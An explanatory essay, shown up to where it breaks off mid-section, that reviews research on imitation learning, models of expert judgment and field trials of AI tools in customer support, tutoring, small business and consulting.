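Imitation learning trains a model to maximize the sum of log p(a | s), where a is the action an expert took in recorded situation s. Suppose a company's logs contain 100 chats that look alike, and the experts gave a refund in 30 of them. A model that assigns probability p to a refund scores 30 log p + 70 log(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.3. With enough data, training recovers how often experts took each action in each recorded situation. The formula has no term for whether the refund was right, why the expert gave it, or what the expert saw that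 wasn't logged.

A model trained on many experts' records learns a blend of them. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model which reproduces this blend exactly cannot outscore the best expert, provided that each expert is equally likely to handle each case. If one expert is right 80% of the time and another 60%, the model is right 70% of the time.

A model doesn't have to reproduce the blend, though. The software that turns probabilities into a reply has a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model takes each action as often as it predicts the experts would. Near 0, it almost always takes the most probable action. This amounts to a vote among the experts, which can perform better than any one of them.

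### Models of judges

Psychologists used simple formulas to copy experts long before language models existed. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) used ratings from 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients. Each psychologist rated how psychotic each of 861 patients seemed, based on 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. Goldberg then fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to match each psychologist's ratings as closely as possible, without using the patients' actual diagnoses.

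86% of the formulas predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologists they copied. The average correlation with the true diagnosis, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for their formulas. When Goldberg built the formulas from a seventh of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still did better than the psychologists 79% of the time.

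The formulas did better because people are inconsistent. A tired psychologist may rate the same scores differently on Monday and Friday, while a formula always gives the same answer. Goldberg's averages allow a rough accounting. The psychologists' ratings correlated at 0.77 with their own formulas, so following those formulas imperfectly reduced the 0.31 to about 0.24. Skill that the formulas missed, such as reading an unusual combination of scores correctly, added back about 0.046:

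0.31 × 0.77 + 0.046 ≈ 0.28.

When the psychologists departed from the formulas fitted to their ratings, they were sometimes careless and sometimes right. The formulas removed both and were slightly more accurate than the psychologists, because the carelessness lowered accuracy more than the extra skill raised it. Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings also removed most of the carelessness, and reached 0.35. A formula fitted to those averages reached only 0.33, because there was little inconsistency left to remove and the extra skill was still lost.

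Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, tested whether the formulas had captured how experts weigh evidence. He compared them with formulas whose weights were random except for the direction of each factor, so that better test scores, for instance, always counted in a student's favor. The table gives the average correlation between each set of predictions and the true values.

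| What the judges estimated | Judges | Formulas copied from judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

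Random weights did about as well as the copied ones, and equal weights did better than both, so the experts' own weights contributed little. People had contributed by choosing the factors and knowing whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. Dawes thought the experts' real skill was knowing what to look for. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each, and rated overall severity. The ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the recorded features did.

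Later reviews support the finding that models of judges tend to outperform the judges themselves, though the advantage over experts is small. Armstrong (2001) reports in *Judgmental Bootstrapping* that a 1981 review by Camerer concluded that such models should improve judgments under "almost any realistic task conditions". Armstrong also counted eleven comparisons, in which the models did better in eight, worse in one and equally well in two. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, pooled 35 studies covering 52 tasks and found an average gain in correlation of 0.07. The gain was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, with a 95% confidence interval for experts from −0.07 to 0.10.

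A model that copies experts' rule also copies any mistakes in it. Armstrong describes a 1917 study in which experts rated 500 ears of corn to predict the size of the crop. A formula matched their ratings closely but had little relationship with the actual yield, because the experts put too much weight on the length of the ear. Applying a mistaken rule more consistently can make predictions worse.

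### Outplaying the players

Language models can copy behavior far more complicated than a weighted sum, and a vote among experts can improve that behavior too. If 11 experts each answer correctly 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of them will be right 98.8% of the time. The vote does better still if the wrong answers are scattered over many possibilities, because the right answer then needs only to be the most common one.

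Zhang and colleagues showed the effect in chess. They trained models to predict the next move, using only online games between players rated below a certain level. The models saw lists of moves and final results, but never a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program set to reduced levels. At a temperature near 0, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500.

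Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions. Choosing the most probable move instead of sampling from the blend of players' moves raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. That makes sense if weak players make reasonable moves until they blunder, and different players blunder in different positions, because choosing the most probable move would then filter out the blunders.

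A third model, which learned from players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players vary less in their choices, and in the paper's data, moves in openings and other common positions did become less varied as ratings rose. Three models are too few to establish the cause. If the explanation is right, an assistant trained only on the chats of a company's best agents is more likely to match those agents than to exceed them, because they make fewer scattered mistakes for a vote to remove.

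In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea with facts about fictional people and places. They created simulated experts who each believed a mixture of true and false claims, and trained a small language model on paragraphs these experts wrote. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The false beliefs were random, so the true answer was usually the most common one, even though only a fifth of the experts gave it.

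People often share misconceptions, and then the vote fails. Abreu and colleagues showed that a model can still succeed if experts mostly write about what they know. In a support company, 90 general agents might misunderstand a tax rule that 10 billing specialists understand. If the specialists handle most of the chats about tax, the most common recorded answer will still be right. Some of the judgment would then come from how the company routes chats.

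In their remaining experiment, Abreu and colleagues asked questions that required combining two facts when no single expert knew both. One expert might know which country a person was born in, and another might know that country's currency. A model that has learned both facts, and how such facts fit together, can give an answer that no single expert could. Of these results, this is the closest to choosing well in cases the examples don't cover, but it concerns combining facts. A worker facing an unusual case must also decide which facts matter.

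### When the experts' mistakes line up

If experts are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are random slips, a vote among many of them removes nearly all of the mistakes. But if they all fail on the same fifth of cases, the vote is also right only 80% of the time, and every agent who uses the assistant receives the same wrong answers.

A vote can even remove good judgment that some experts have. In the case of the customer whose unsaved notes exist only on the phone, suppose one agent in four would think to ask about this before recommending a reinstall. The customer would have a 25% chance of keeping the notes with a randomly assigned agent, but no chance with the agents' most common reply, unless something in the chat lets the model recognize the unusual case.

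Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors from experts' behavior is not evidence that a model can find solutions no expert could devise. The chess result shows that a model can make fewer mistakes than the people it learned from, which is also valuable in customer support. Showing that a model can handle the unusual cases would take a different kind of evidence.

### The screen that nobody logged

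Suppose that in the 100 chats with 30 refunds, the agents had a second screen showing the courier's report on each parcel. They gave a refund when the report showed a fault and refused otherwise, and all 100 decisions were correct. The log contains the conversations but not the courier's reports.

A model trained on this log cannot distinguish the 30 customers who were due refunds from the 70 who were not, however many chats the log contains. If it always picks the more common action, it refuses everyone and is wrong about the 30% who were due refunds. If it reproduces the experts' frequencies, it gives refunds to a random 30% of customers. It then wrongly refuses 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of all customers and wrongly pays another 0.7 × 0.3 = 21%, for a total error rate of 42%.

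The experts in this example were perfectly consistent, but their decisions look random to anyone who has only the transcript. Treating unexplained variation as noise improved the predictions in Goldberg's study, but here it discards the experts' expertise, which is what produced the variation. A company can't tell from the log alone which of the two cases it is dealing with.

Armstrong discusses a similar problem, which the psychologist Paul Meehl called the "broken leg" cue. A formula that predicts horse races from past results will do badly if a horse has just broken its leg, but anyone who sees the horse will know not to bet on it. Armstrong adds that no researcher had found the problem serious in practice, and that formulas tended to beat experts even in some comparisons where the experts seemed to have more information. But Dawes argued for formulas in cases where people and formulas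 use the same recorded facts, so much of this research had little chance of detecting the problem. It should matter most in jobs like the copier technicians', where the decisive fact was that somebody had refilled the toner bottle.

An agent using the assistant can still look at the second screen, and will catch the mistake if they know the screen matters. Asking experts to record their reasons could add some of the missing information to the training data. Logging the screen itself is the most direct remedy, but giving a model more information also carries a risk.

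### Learning the wrong cue

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate that risk with a model that learns to drive by watching a person. One version sees the road and the dashboard, and another sees only the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings the light and the braking nearly always go together, so the first version learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the model brakes, and the model doesn't brake because the light is off. The version without the dashboard has to learn to brake for pedestrians, and drives well.

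The researchers reproduced the problem in simple simulations and video games. They showed the model the expert's previous action, for instance as a small number in the corner of the screen in the game Pong. With this information, the model predicted the expert's moves in unseen recordings slightly better, but it scored worse when it played. They also cite a driving study in a realistic video game. A model that could see the car's recent path predicted the expert better than one that couldn't, but it drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

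A support log could easily contain a cue like the brake light. Suppose agents set a chat's category to "refund" just after deciding to give one and just before telling the customer. A model could learn to propose refunds when it sees that category. It would predict the agents' messages very well, but fail to suggest a refund when a novice agent was waiting for advice before setting the category. A company that tests its assistant on how well it predicts messages in unseen chats would miss this, because agents had set the category in those chats too.

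de Haan and colleagues repaired the problem by training a model that could act on different sets of cues and then finding out which set worked. They either asked an expert what to do in situations where the different versions disagreed, or let the versions act and kept the one that scored best. Both methods require more than a fixed collection of recordings.

The problem persists in newer systems. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists driving models that learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and general-purpose robot models that tie their actions to the camera angle and ignore the instruction. It describes the problem as an ongoing hazard of imitation learning. Researchers have fixed individual cases, but nobody has shown that a fix for one works on the others. The general remedy, consulting an expert during training, is expensive.

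### Small errors that add up

A model that copies experts one step at a time can also accumulate mistakes over a long task. The recordings mostly show situations that experts get into. After a mistake, the model may face a situation for which it has no examples to follow, which makes another mistake more likely. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the upper bound on the error from plain imitation therefore grows with the square of the task's length.

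Suppose a model errs on 1% of steps in situations the experts reached. In a 20-step chat, the expected number of mistakes would be 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 if mistakes had no effect on later steps. The worst-case bound is 20² × 0.01 = 4.

To see how mistakes could multiply this much, suppose the model makes all its errors at the first step. An average error rate of 1% over 20 steps then means a 20% chance of a wrong start. If a wrong start ruins all 20 steps, the expected number of mistakes is 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the risk is spread evenly and the first mistake still ruins everything after it, the expected number is about 2. Mistakes do less damage in real chats, because a customer can say "no, that's the wrong order" and bring the conversation back.

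The bound also counts every wrong step as a separate loss, but many companies care about one result per chat, such as whether the agent solved the problem. The chance of making at least one mistake in the 20 steps is at most 20%, so copying errors can lower the success rate by at most 20 percentage points, whatever happens after the first mistake. According to more recent theory, the number of recordings needed for a given quality need not grow with the length of the task when training maximizes the probability of whole recorded sequences, as it does for language models. This holds if the total score for a task stays within a fixed range and the experts' behavior is not too complex for the model to learn. Length alone is therefore less of a problem than the original bound suggests.

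To address this, Ross and Bagnell gradually handed control from the expert to the model over repeated rounds of training, so that the model learned from situations its own actions had produced. This method performed better in tests on a racing game and a Mario game. With an assistant, the worker can also keep errors from compounding. If the worker corrects a bad suggestion, the model bases its next one on a sensible conversation, but if the worker sends everything unread, the model is in effect running the chat alone.

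### Style without substance

In 2023, many developers tried to make small open models behave like ChatGPT by training them on its answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined the results. The imitating models picked up ChatGPT's style and got better at following instructions, but they fell short in factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. People hired to compare the answers had trouble noticing these shortcomings.

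Those models are long out of date, but the finding still shows which parts of behavior are easy to copy. A model is trained on polite openings and a confident tone in nearly every example, while the fact that settles a particular question may appear only once. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* concluded that better performance on the hard tasks would have to come mainly from a stronger base model, meaning the model before it was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

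An assistant trained on support chats might likewise reproduce the best agents' warmth from a few thousand examples without learning how they diagnosed unusual faults. Customer ratings would probably not reveal this, since customers at the meal service responded much more to tone than to whether the agent offered a remedy.

### Copying whoever had the easy chats

All of the failures so far could occur even if the company copied the right experts. Choosing those experts is also difficult, because agents' results depend partly on the cases they get. In this invented example, two agents each handle 100 chats.

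| | Easy chats solved | Hard chats solved | All chats solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 72 of 80 (90%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 80% |
| Ben | 38 of 40 (95%) | 30 of 60 (50%) | 68% |

Ben is better at both easy and hard chats, but Ana has the better average because most of her chats were easy. A company that copies the agent with the better average will therefore copy the weaker agent, and it will have only eight examples of a hard chat that went well.

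Selecting individual chats instead of agents helps only partly. If the company keeps every solved chat from both agents, it gets 110 easy chats and 38 hard ones. Hard chats were 40% of the work but would make up only 26% of the training examples, so the assistant would have less material on the hard cases, where novices most need help.

The difficulty of chats doesn't always differ this much between agents. At Alibaba, refunds made up about the same share of chats for the strongest and weakest agents, although one refund request can be much harder than another. Companies can reduce the problem by assigning chats at random for a while, or by comparing agents on the same kinds of chat.

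Experts can also look more accurate than they are because their decisions influence the outcomes. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who decides certain customers will tip badly, serves them less attentively and gets small tips. The waiter's records would show excellent predictions. Similarly, a support agent who believes a complaint is hopeless may give up early, and the unsolved chat in the log will then seem to prove the agent right.

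Ignoring outcomes doesn't solve the problem, however. Goldberg looked for ways to identify the best psychologists without knowing the true diagnoses, but neither their consistency nor their agreement with the group was a reliable guide. The formulas of psychologists who disagreed with the group were either much better or much worse than the others.

### Models that do more than imitate

Today's assistants usually start from a language model that has already been through two other stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous range of sources, which is also imitation, but of far more people than any company employs. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the model on outcomes. The model attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A model can discover a good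 solution this way even if nobody demonstrated it. Current models are therefore not bound by the limits of pure imitation, but these two stages help with some of the failures much more than with others.

Pretraining does the most to keep a model from copying experts' style without the knowledge behind it. A model that has already learned how phones store data can infer that deleting an app might erase unsaved notes, even if no agent in the company's chat logs ever warned a customer. The model then needs to learn only the company's own products, rules and manner from the logs.

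Training on outcomes helps most with errors that add up and with wrong cues. A model that practices whole tasks regularly faces the results of its own mistakes and gets credit for recovering from them. A model that waits for the brake light before braking will crash in practice and score badly, and de Haan and colleagues used such scores to identify the right cues. The improvement depends on what the score measures, though. If developers reward an assistant for customer ratings, they may introduce a new wrong cue, and the assistant may learn to sound warm when it should be finding the fault.

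Neither stage can supply information that appeared only on an unlogged screen. A model with broad knowledge may suggest that the agent check the courier's report, because refunds often depend on it. Training on outcomes can encourage such suggestions if they lead to better results. But the model cannot make the right decision until somebody gives it the report's contents or the company gives it access to the screen.

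Outcome training can correct for easy and hard cases when the model attempts the same task several times. The attempts all face the same difficulty, so the one with the best result really was better. This works well for programming problems with automatic tests, but a support company can't send the same customer through ten different conversations. Its model has to practice on simulated customers, who may not behave like real ones, or learn from real chats, in which Ana still has the easier queue.

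## Does it help to record experts' reasons as well as their actions?

A support chat doesn't show why the agent wrote each message, so a model can at best infer the reasons. A company could instead ask its experts what they noticed, what they decided to do and why, and build the assistant around their answers. Researchers have tried this in math tutoring, where novice tutors often respond to a wrong answer with vague praise or just give the correct answer.

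### Three decisions before a reply

*Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called Bridge, which the researchers developed with four experienced math teachers. They asked teachers to rewrite the tutor's reply in excerpts from real online tutoring chats where a student in first to fifth grade had made a mistake. The researchers and teachers then met weekly to discuss what the teachers had noticed, how they wanted to react and why.

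These discussions produced a sequence of three decisions. The teacher names the kind of error, such as a guess, a careless slip or a misreading of the question. The teacher then picks a strategy, such as giving a hint or simplifying the problem, and states the intention behind it, such as diagnosing the mistake or motivating the student. Finally, the teacher replies to the student. Teachers labeled 700 conversations this way.

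The model receives the three labels along with the conversation. An assistant that works from the conversation alone writes its reply from p(reply | conversation), while Bridge uses

p(reply | conversation, error, strategy, intention).

In one of the chats, a student answered 11 for 15 − 6. The human tutor praised the effort. GPT-4, given only the conversation, congratulated the student as if the answer were correct. When it also had a teacher's three decisions, it told the student that 11 was close and showed how to do the subtraction in two steps.

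### Whose decisions helped

The researchers recruited other teachers online and showed them pairs of replies, one of which came from the original tutor, without saying who had written them. The teachers rated which reply they would rather use on a scale from −2 (strongly prefer the original) to 2 (strongly prefer the new one).

| Who wrote the new reply | Who made the three decisions | Average preference |
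|---|---|---|
| Experienced teacher | The same teacher | 1.26 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4 | Experienced teacher | 0.95 |
| GPT-4 | Nobody | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 | Random choice | 0.32 |

Giving GPT-4 the teachers' decisions raised its score by 76%. Random decisions lowered it, so extra instructions alone don't explain the improvement.

GPT-4 did about as well when it made the decisions itself. This matters because no expert is present in a live session to label the student's error. It also suggests that the teachers contributed mainly by working out which questions to ask before replying, much as Dawes thought that experts' skill was knowing what to look for. The model still needs enough judgment to answer those questions. The weaker GPT-3.5 scored lower with its own decisions (0.36) than with none (0.47). The researchers attribute this to the model correcting nearly every mistake directly.

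The study does not show that recording reasons works better than copying good transcripts. Without the decisions, GPT-4 had only a general instruction to be useful and caring. The researchers trained some smaller models on their data but left them out of the comparison because their replies were so poor. A fair test would be to train a strong model on the same teachers' replies, with and without the reasons. Teachers rated the replies, and no student saw the new ones.

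### Bridge in live tutoring

Students did see the results in a later trial, *Tutor CoPilot*. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) built Bridge into the chat software of FEV Tutor, an online tutoring company. When a tutor presses a button, the software sends GPT-4 the last ten messages, the lesson topic and a strategy, and GPT-4 suggests a message. The tutor can edit it, ask for another or choose a different strategy from a menu.

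The researchers randomly assigned 900 tutors to work with or without the tool. A school district in the southern United States selected about 1,800 students who had scored below grade level in math. Some tutors and students did not take part in a session during the two months from late March 2024, so the results cover 783 tutors, 1,013 students and 4,136 sessions.

Most sessions ended with an "exit ticket", a short test that the student had to pass without the tutor's help before moving on to the next topic. Students passed in 66% of sessions with tutors who had the tool and 62% of sessions with tutors who didn't. For the lowest-rated third of tutors, the pass rate was 65% with the tool and 56% without it. For the least experienced third, it was 68% with the tool and 61% without it. The lowest-rated third gained an estimated 5.9 percentage points more than the highest-rated third, but the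 margin of error was about 7 points, so the evidence that weaker tutors gained more is suggestive at best.

Tutors used the tool in only about 29% of the sessions where they had it. By the same calculation as for Alibaba's agents, using it raised the pass rate by about 0.04 / 0.29, or 14 percentage points. That figure is too high if tutors learned from the tool and taught better even when they didn't use it. Some of the gain may also have come from training. Tutors with the tool studied real student mistakes alongside comments and expert-style replies, then practiced in pairs, while the control group took the company's standard course.

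### What changed in the tutors' messages

The researchers trained software to label the teaching strategy in each of about 241,000 tutor messages. When tutors had the tool, the odds that they asked the student to explain their reasoning in a given message rose by 10%, and the odds that they asked a guiding question rose by 6%. The odds of generic encouragement fell by 9%. The first version of the paper also reported that tutors gave away fewer answers. A later analysis, which accounted for repeated sessions between the same tutor and student, estimated a drop of 5% that could easily be due to chance. The increase in guiding questions was also not statistically significant under one alternative method.

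Among the lowest-rated third of tutors, the odds of asking for an explanation rose by 21%, but guiding questions did not increase. Among the highest-rated third, guiding questions rose by 16% and giving away answers fell by 11%. A tutor can ask "How did you get that?" after almost any mistake, but has to understand the particular mistake to ask a good guiding question. So the weakest tutors may have picked up the habit that takes less understanding of the student's mistake. This is only one interpretation of several subgroup comparisons, and the tool could have written either kind of message for the tutors.

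Some tutors said the suggestions were "too smart" for the student's grade and that they had to simplify them. So tutors still had to judge what a particular child would understand.

The trial found no effect on end-of-year math scores, but it had little chance of finding one. Wang and colleagues estimated that 30 sessions with the tool would lead to 0.04 × 30 = 1.2 more passed exit tickets per student. In earlier data, each passed ticket was associated with a test score 0.02 SD higher, so the expected gain was only 0.024 SD. Detecting a gain that small would take a full-year trial with about 16,000 students across the treatment and control groups.

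### What stated reasons leave out

Experts may be wrong about their own reasons. Suppose a teacher says they simplify a problem when the student is confused, but they actually do so when the student pauses for a long time before typing. An assistant built on the stated rule would miss the pauses.

The teachers tested Bridge's three steps by applying them to new conversations, and two teachers who had not helped design the steps could also use them easily. This shows that the steps are workable, but not that teachers think this way unprompted, because an explanation invented afterwards could pass the same test.

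A stated reason can be useful even if it is not the real one. The teachers' labels improved GPT-4's replies and random labels made them worse, so the teachers' labels held real information about each case. They did not hold everything, though. GPT-4 scored 0.54 without labels and 0.95 with them, while the teachers scored 1.26, so the labels closed

(0.95 − 0.54) / (1.26 − 0.54) ≈ 57%

of the gap. Some of the rest may be knowledge that the labels failed to capture, and some may be that GPT-4 wrote less well than the teachers. Wang and colleagues themselves caution that their method condenses what experts know, so models and novices who follow it may still have incomplete information or misconceptions.

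A British trial illustrates more concretely what written reasons can miss. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025) tested a model with 165 students aged 13 to 15 on Eedi, an online math platform. The model received each student's wrong answer and a written explanation of the misconception behind it. Seventeen expert tutors reviewed every message before the student saw it, and could edit or replace it.

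The tutors sent 74% of the messages unchanged and found factual errors in only five of 3,617. Pacing was the most common reason for edits, accounting for 44% of them. The model had a written account of what the student had misunderstood, but it kept asking thoughtful questions after students had understood the point or run out of patience, and it often took a person to notice this. Another 20% of edits adjusted the tone.

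### Checking before release

Eedi's tutors contributed their judgment by checking what the model wrote instead of explaining how they would have written it. Students who chatted with the checked model answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for students who chatted with a human tutor alone. The interval for the difference ran from −1.4 to 12.4 percentage points, so the checked model was probably at least as good as a tutor alone. The tutors were experts, so the trial provides little evidence about how well novices would check the model's writing.

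Dang and Nguyen studied a less labor-intensive version, in which a tutor checked material once for a whole class. In the study's second year, the lecturer for the macroeconomics half of the course used AI to produce podcasts, answers to common questions and study guides. A tutor the students knew compared everything with the course slides before release. Producing and checking the material took about half an hour a week. The microeconomics half had no such material.

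The average final exam mark, out of 50, rose by 0.73 in macroeconomics from the year before and fell by 1.61 in microeconomics. The estimated benefit is the difference between these changes, 2.34 marks, and most of it comes from the decline in microeconomics. The share of students below 60%, an important grade boundary in British degrees, fell from 23.5% to 10.6% in macroeconomics and rose from 7.1% to 18.8% in microeconomics, a relative improvement of 24.7 percentage points for macroeconomics. Students could have produced the same pattern by moving revision time from microeconomics to macroeconomics. The researchers found no sign of this but could not rule it out.

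The improvement stopped at about the 60% boundary. The share of students reaching 70%, the boundary for the highest grade, barely changed. Under the marking scheme, students can score in the 60s by stating and using the standard models accurately, but they need to apply them to unfamiliar cases to score higher. Dang and Nguyen suggest that the materials helped weaker students learn the core content but added little beyond it. That would fit the idea that copied expertise helps more with ordinary cases than with unusual ones, although they had no marks for individual questions to test this.

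They argue more broadly that gaps narrow when users don't have to sort good AI output from bad. The organization providing the AI can do that for them by choosing good training examples, designing a math tutor that withholds answers, or having a tutor check the output.

Tutor CoPilot is a difficult case for this argument because the tutors decided which suggestions to send, yet weaker tutors seem to have gained at least as much as stronger ones. Dang and Nguyen could reply that most suggestions were good enough to need little sorting, but then their theory cannot predict who will gain unless someone measures the quality of the suggestions beforehand. They propose a better test, in which some students get checked material and others get the same material unchecked.

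### Did the tutors learn the reasoning?

The exit tickets, the next-topic questions on Eedi and the economics exam all measured what students could do without AI, but neither tutoring trial measured what the tutors could do without it. The tutors had the tool while teaching, so a student's exit ticket reflects the tutor's assisted performance.

The only evidence about the tutors' own learning is self-reported. After the Tutor CoPilot trial, 726 tutors rated how confident they were at recognizing students' mistakes and how effective they were at helping to fix them. Tutors who had the tool gave much the same ratings as those who did not. Such ratings are a weak measure of actual skill, and the control tutors already rated their effectiveness at 3.8 out of 4, which left almost no room for higher ratings. In the British trial, three of the five tutors interviewed said that reviewing the model's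 messages had taught them something. One said she used to work out the misconception herself, whereas the model prompted students to explain what had led them to an answer.

A tutor can use a well-reasoned suggestion without understanding the reasoning behind it. Tutor CoPilot's menu names a strategy, which gives the tutor more to learn from than a suggested reply alone would. But a tutor can choose "simplify the question" and send the result without working out what the student misunderstood.

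Researchers could use Bridge's labels to test whether tutors learn to diagnose errors and choose strategies themselves. At the end of a trial, they could switch off the tool, show both groups of tutors new student mistakes, and ask them to name the error and choose a strategy before replying. If tutors who had used the tool learned this reasoning from it, their choices should match those of experienced teachers more often than the control group's do, including on mistakes where the usual strategy would be wrong.

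## Who can tell good advice from bad?

A tutor who sends a poor suggestion usually finds out within a minute, because the student is still confused, but a small-business owner who acts on advice about prices or products may not know for months whether it helped. The owner also has to choose which advice to follow, since an assistant can suggest far more changes than anyone could carry out. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, published in *Management Science*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues studied how business owners in Kenya made these choices.

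### Business advice by phone

The researchers recruited 640 small business owners through Facebook advertisements in 2023. The owners ran farms, food stalls, clothing shops, internet cafés and other businesses, and most had been in business for two years or less. A random 322 could ask business questions to a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp. It answered each question with three to five suggestions, and the owner could type a number to learn more about one. The other 318 owners received links to business guides, which almost nobody mentioned using. The researchers warned owners at the start that the assistant's advice could be wrong and encouraged them to think carefully about what to follow.

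Owners reported their sales and profits in four later surveys. On average, those with the assistant did not do clearly better or worse than those without it. But among owners whose businesses had performed in the bottom half beforehand, those with the assistant did nearly 10% worse than those without it. In the top half, they did perhaps 15% better. The two effects differed by more than 0.20 standard deviations.

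The evidence is firmer for the loss among weaker businesses than for the gain among stronger ones, which has a p-value of 0.07 and could be due to chance. Regression to the mean, which made the Alibaba results harder to interpret, is not a problem here because the researchers compared weak businesses with other weak businesses. However, the owners reported their own sales and profits. The results were also weaker on a scale close to a logarithm, though Otis and colleagues consider that scale unsuitable because it gives too much influence to businesses reporting zero sales.

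### Similar advice, different choices

The chat records contain little evidence that the stronger owners asked better questions. Among owners who had the assistant, 90% of the weaker ones and 86% of the stronger ones asked it something. Among those who used it, the weaker owners sent an average of 18.7 messages and the stronger owners 15.5. The median owner in each group received 15 suggestions, and both groups asked about similar topics.

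In their 2024 working paper, Otis and colleagues also trained a program to predict from an owner's questions whether the business had been weak or strong. It was right 49% of the time, no better than a coin toss, and did equally badly with the assistant's answers. The program learned from fewer than 300 owners, so it could have missed subtle differences between the two groups' conversations, but large ones are unlikely.

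When a word appeared in the assistant's answers, owners were more likely to use it later in describing changes to their business, even after the researchers accounted for the words in the owners' questions. The increase was 2.6 percentage points for weaker owners and 3.4 points for stronger ones, so the weaker owners did not go wrong by following more of the advice, either.

Weaker and stronger owners made different kinds of changes. About 41% of weaker owners without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising, and the assistant raised this share by about 12 percentage points. One clothing shop owner, for instance, posted products online and offered a discount on items above 1,000 shillings, or less than $7. That is generic advice that almost any shop could follow. A stronger owner with an internet café started renting out gaming accessories, according to MIT Sloan Management Review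 Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*. Stronger owners with the assistant also used about 20% more uncommon words, such as "detergent" and "headphones", to describe their changes. The researchers take this as a sign that the changes suited the particular business.

Generic advice can be harmful even when it sounds reasonable. Suppose a trader buys an item for 40 shillings and sells it for 50. Cutting the price to 45 halves the profit on each item from 10 shillings to 5, so the trader must sell twice as many to earn the same. A trader who buys at 20 and sells at 50 would need only 20% more sales after the same cut, because the profit falls from 30 to 25. The assistant has these costs only if the trader types them in, just as a support model cannot use a courier's report that nobody logged.

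But discounts and advertising cannot be bad for every business. Stronger owners *without* the assistant mentioned them about 55% of the time, slightly more often than weaker owners with it. If these changes caused the losses, the harm must have depended on which businesses made them or how they made them. The owners' short descriptions don't settle this.

Two chats that Otis and colleagues print in full show what choosing advice involved. A milk seller from the weaker half had lost customers after a supplier's price increase made the milk more expensive. The assistant's suggestions included bulk discounts and, when the seller asked for more detail, an occasional "buy one get one free" offer. Such an offer could ruin a seller whose costs have just gone up. The seller later tried selling yogurt, which failed, and came back for more ideas.

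In the other chat, an owner from the stronger half ran a fast-food stall beside a minibus terminus. When the assistant suggested unusual dishes, the owner objected that they would cost more to make and scare off low-income customers. The assistant then proposed cheap local ingredients and smaller portions. When it later recommended asking customers for feedback, the owner replied that many were passengers passing through, whose opinions might not apply to everyday trade. The two chats show how an owner can use knowledge the assistant lacks to turn a generic suggestion into a useful one, but they are too few to show that stronger owners usually pushed back in this way.

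Otis and colleagues proposed the explanation based on choosing advice after they had the results. In a February 2024 draft, they attributed the weaker owners' losses to asking for help with harder tasks, while later versions instead attributed them to which suggestions the owners chose. The difference in performance comes from a randomized comparison that the researchers planned in advance, but the reason for it is still a hypothesis.

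### When GPT-4 picked the wrong brand

Judging whether advice suited a Kenyan shop was difficult because nobody knew the right answer. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the researchers knew the right answer, the same one that found the 43% and 17% gains for weaker and stronger consultants. It involved 758 staff at Boston Consulting Group and the version of GPT-4 available at the end of April 2023.

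About half of the consultants worked on tasks that suited the model. They invented a shoe for a neglected market and completed up to 18 assignments about it, such as dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. On average, those without AI scored 4.4 out of 10 and those with GPT-4 scored 5.7. A third group, which had GPT-4 as well as videos and documents on how to use it well, scored 5.9.

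The figures of 43% and 17% are less reliable than these averages because they compare each half's score with GPT-4 to the same people's score on an earlier task without it. Both halves probably improved, but regression to the mean likely exaggerated the difference between their gains.

The remaining consultants had to advise a company's chief executive on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interviews changed the answer. The researchers had designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if someone simply pasted in the materials.

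| Group | Right answer | Average time | Rating for coherence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 with guidance on using it | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

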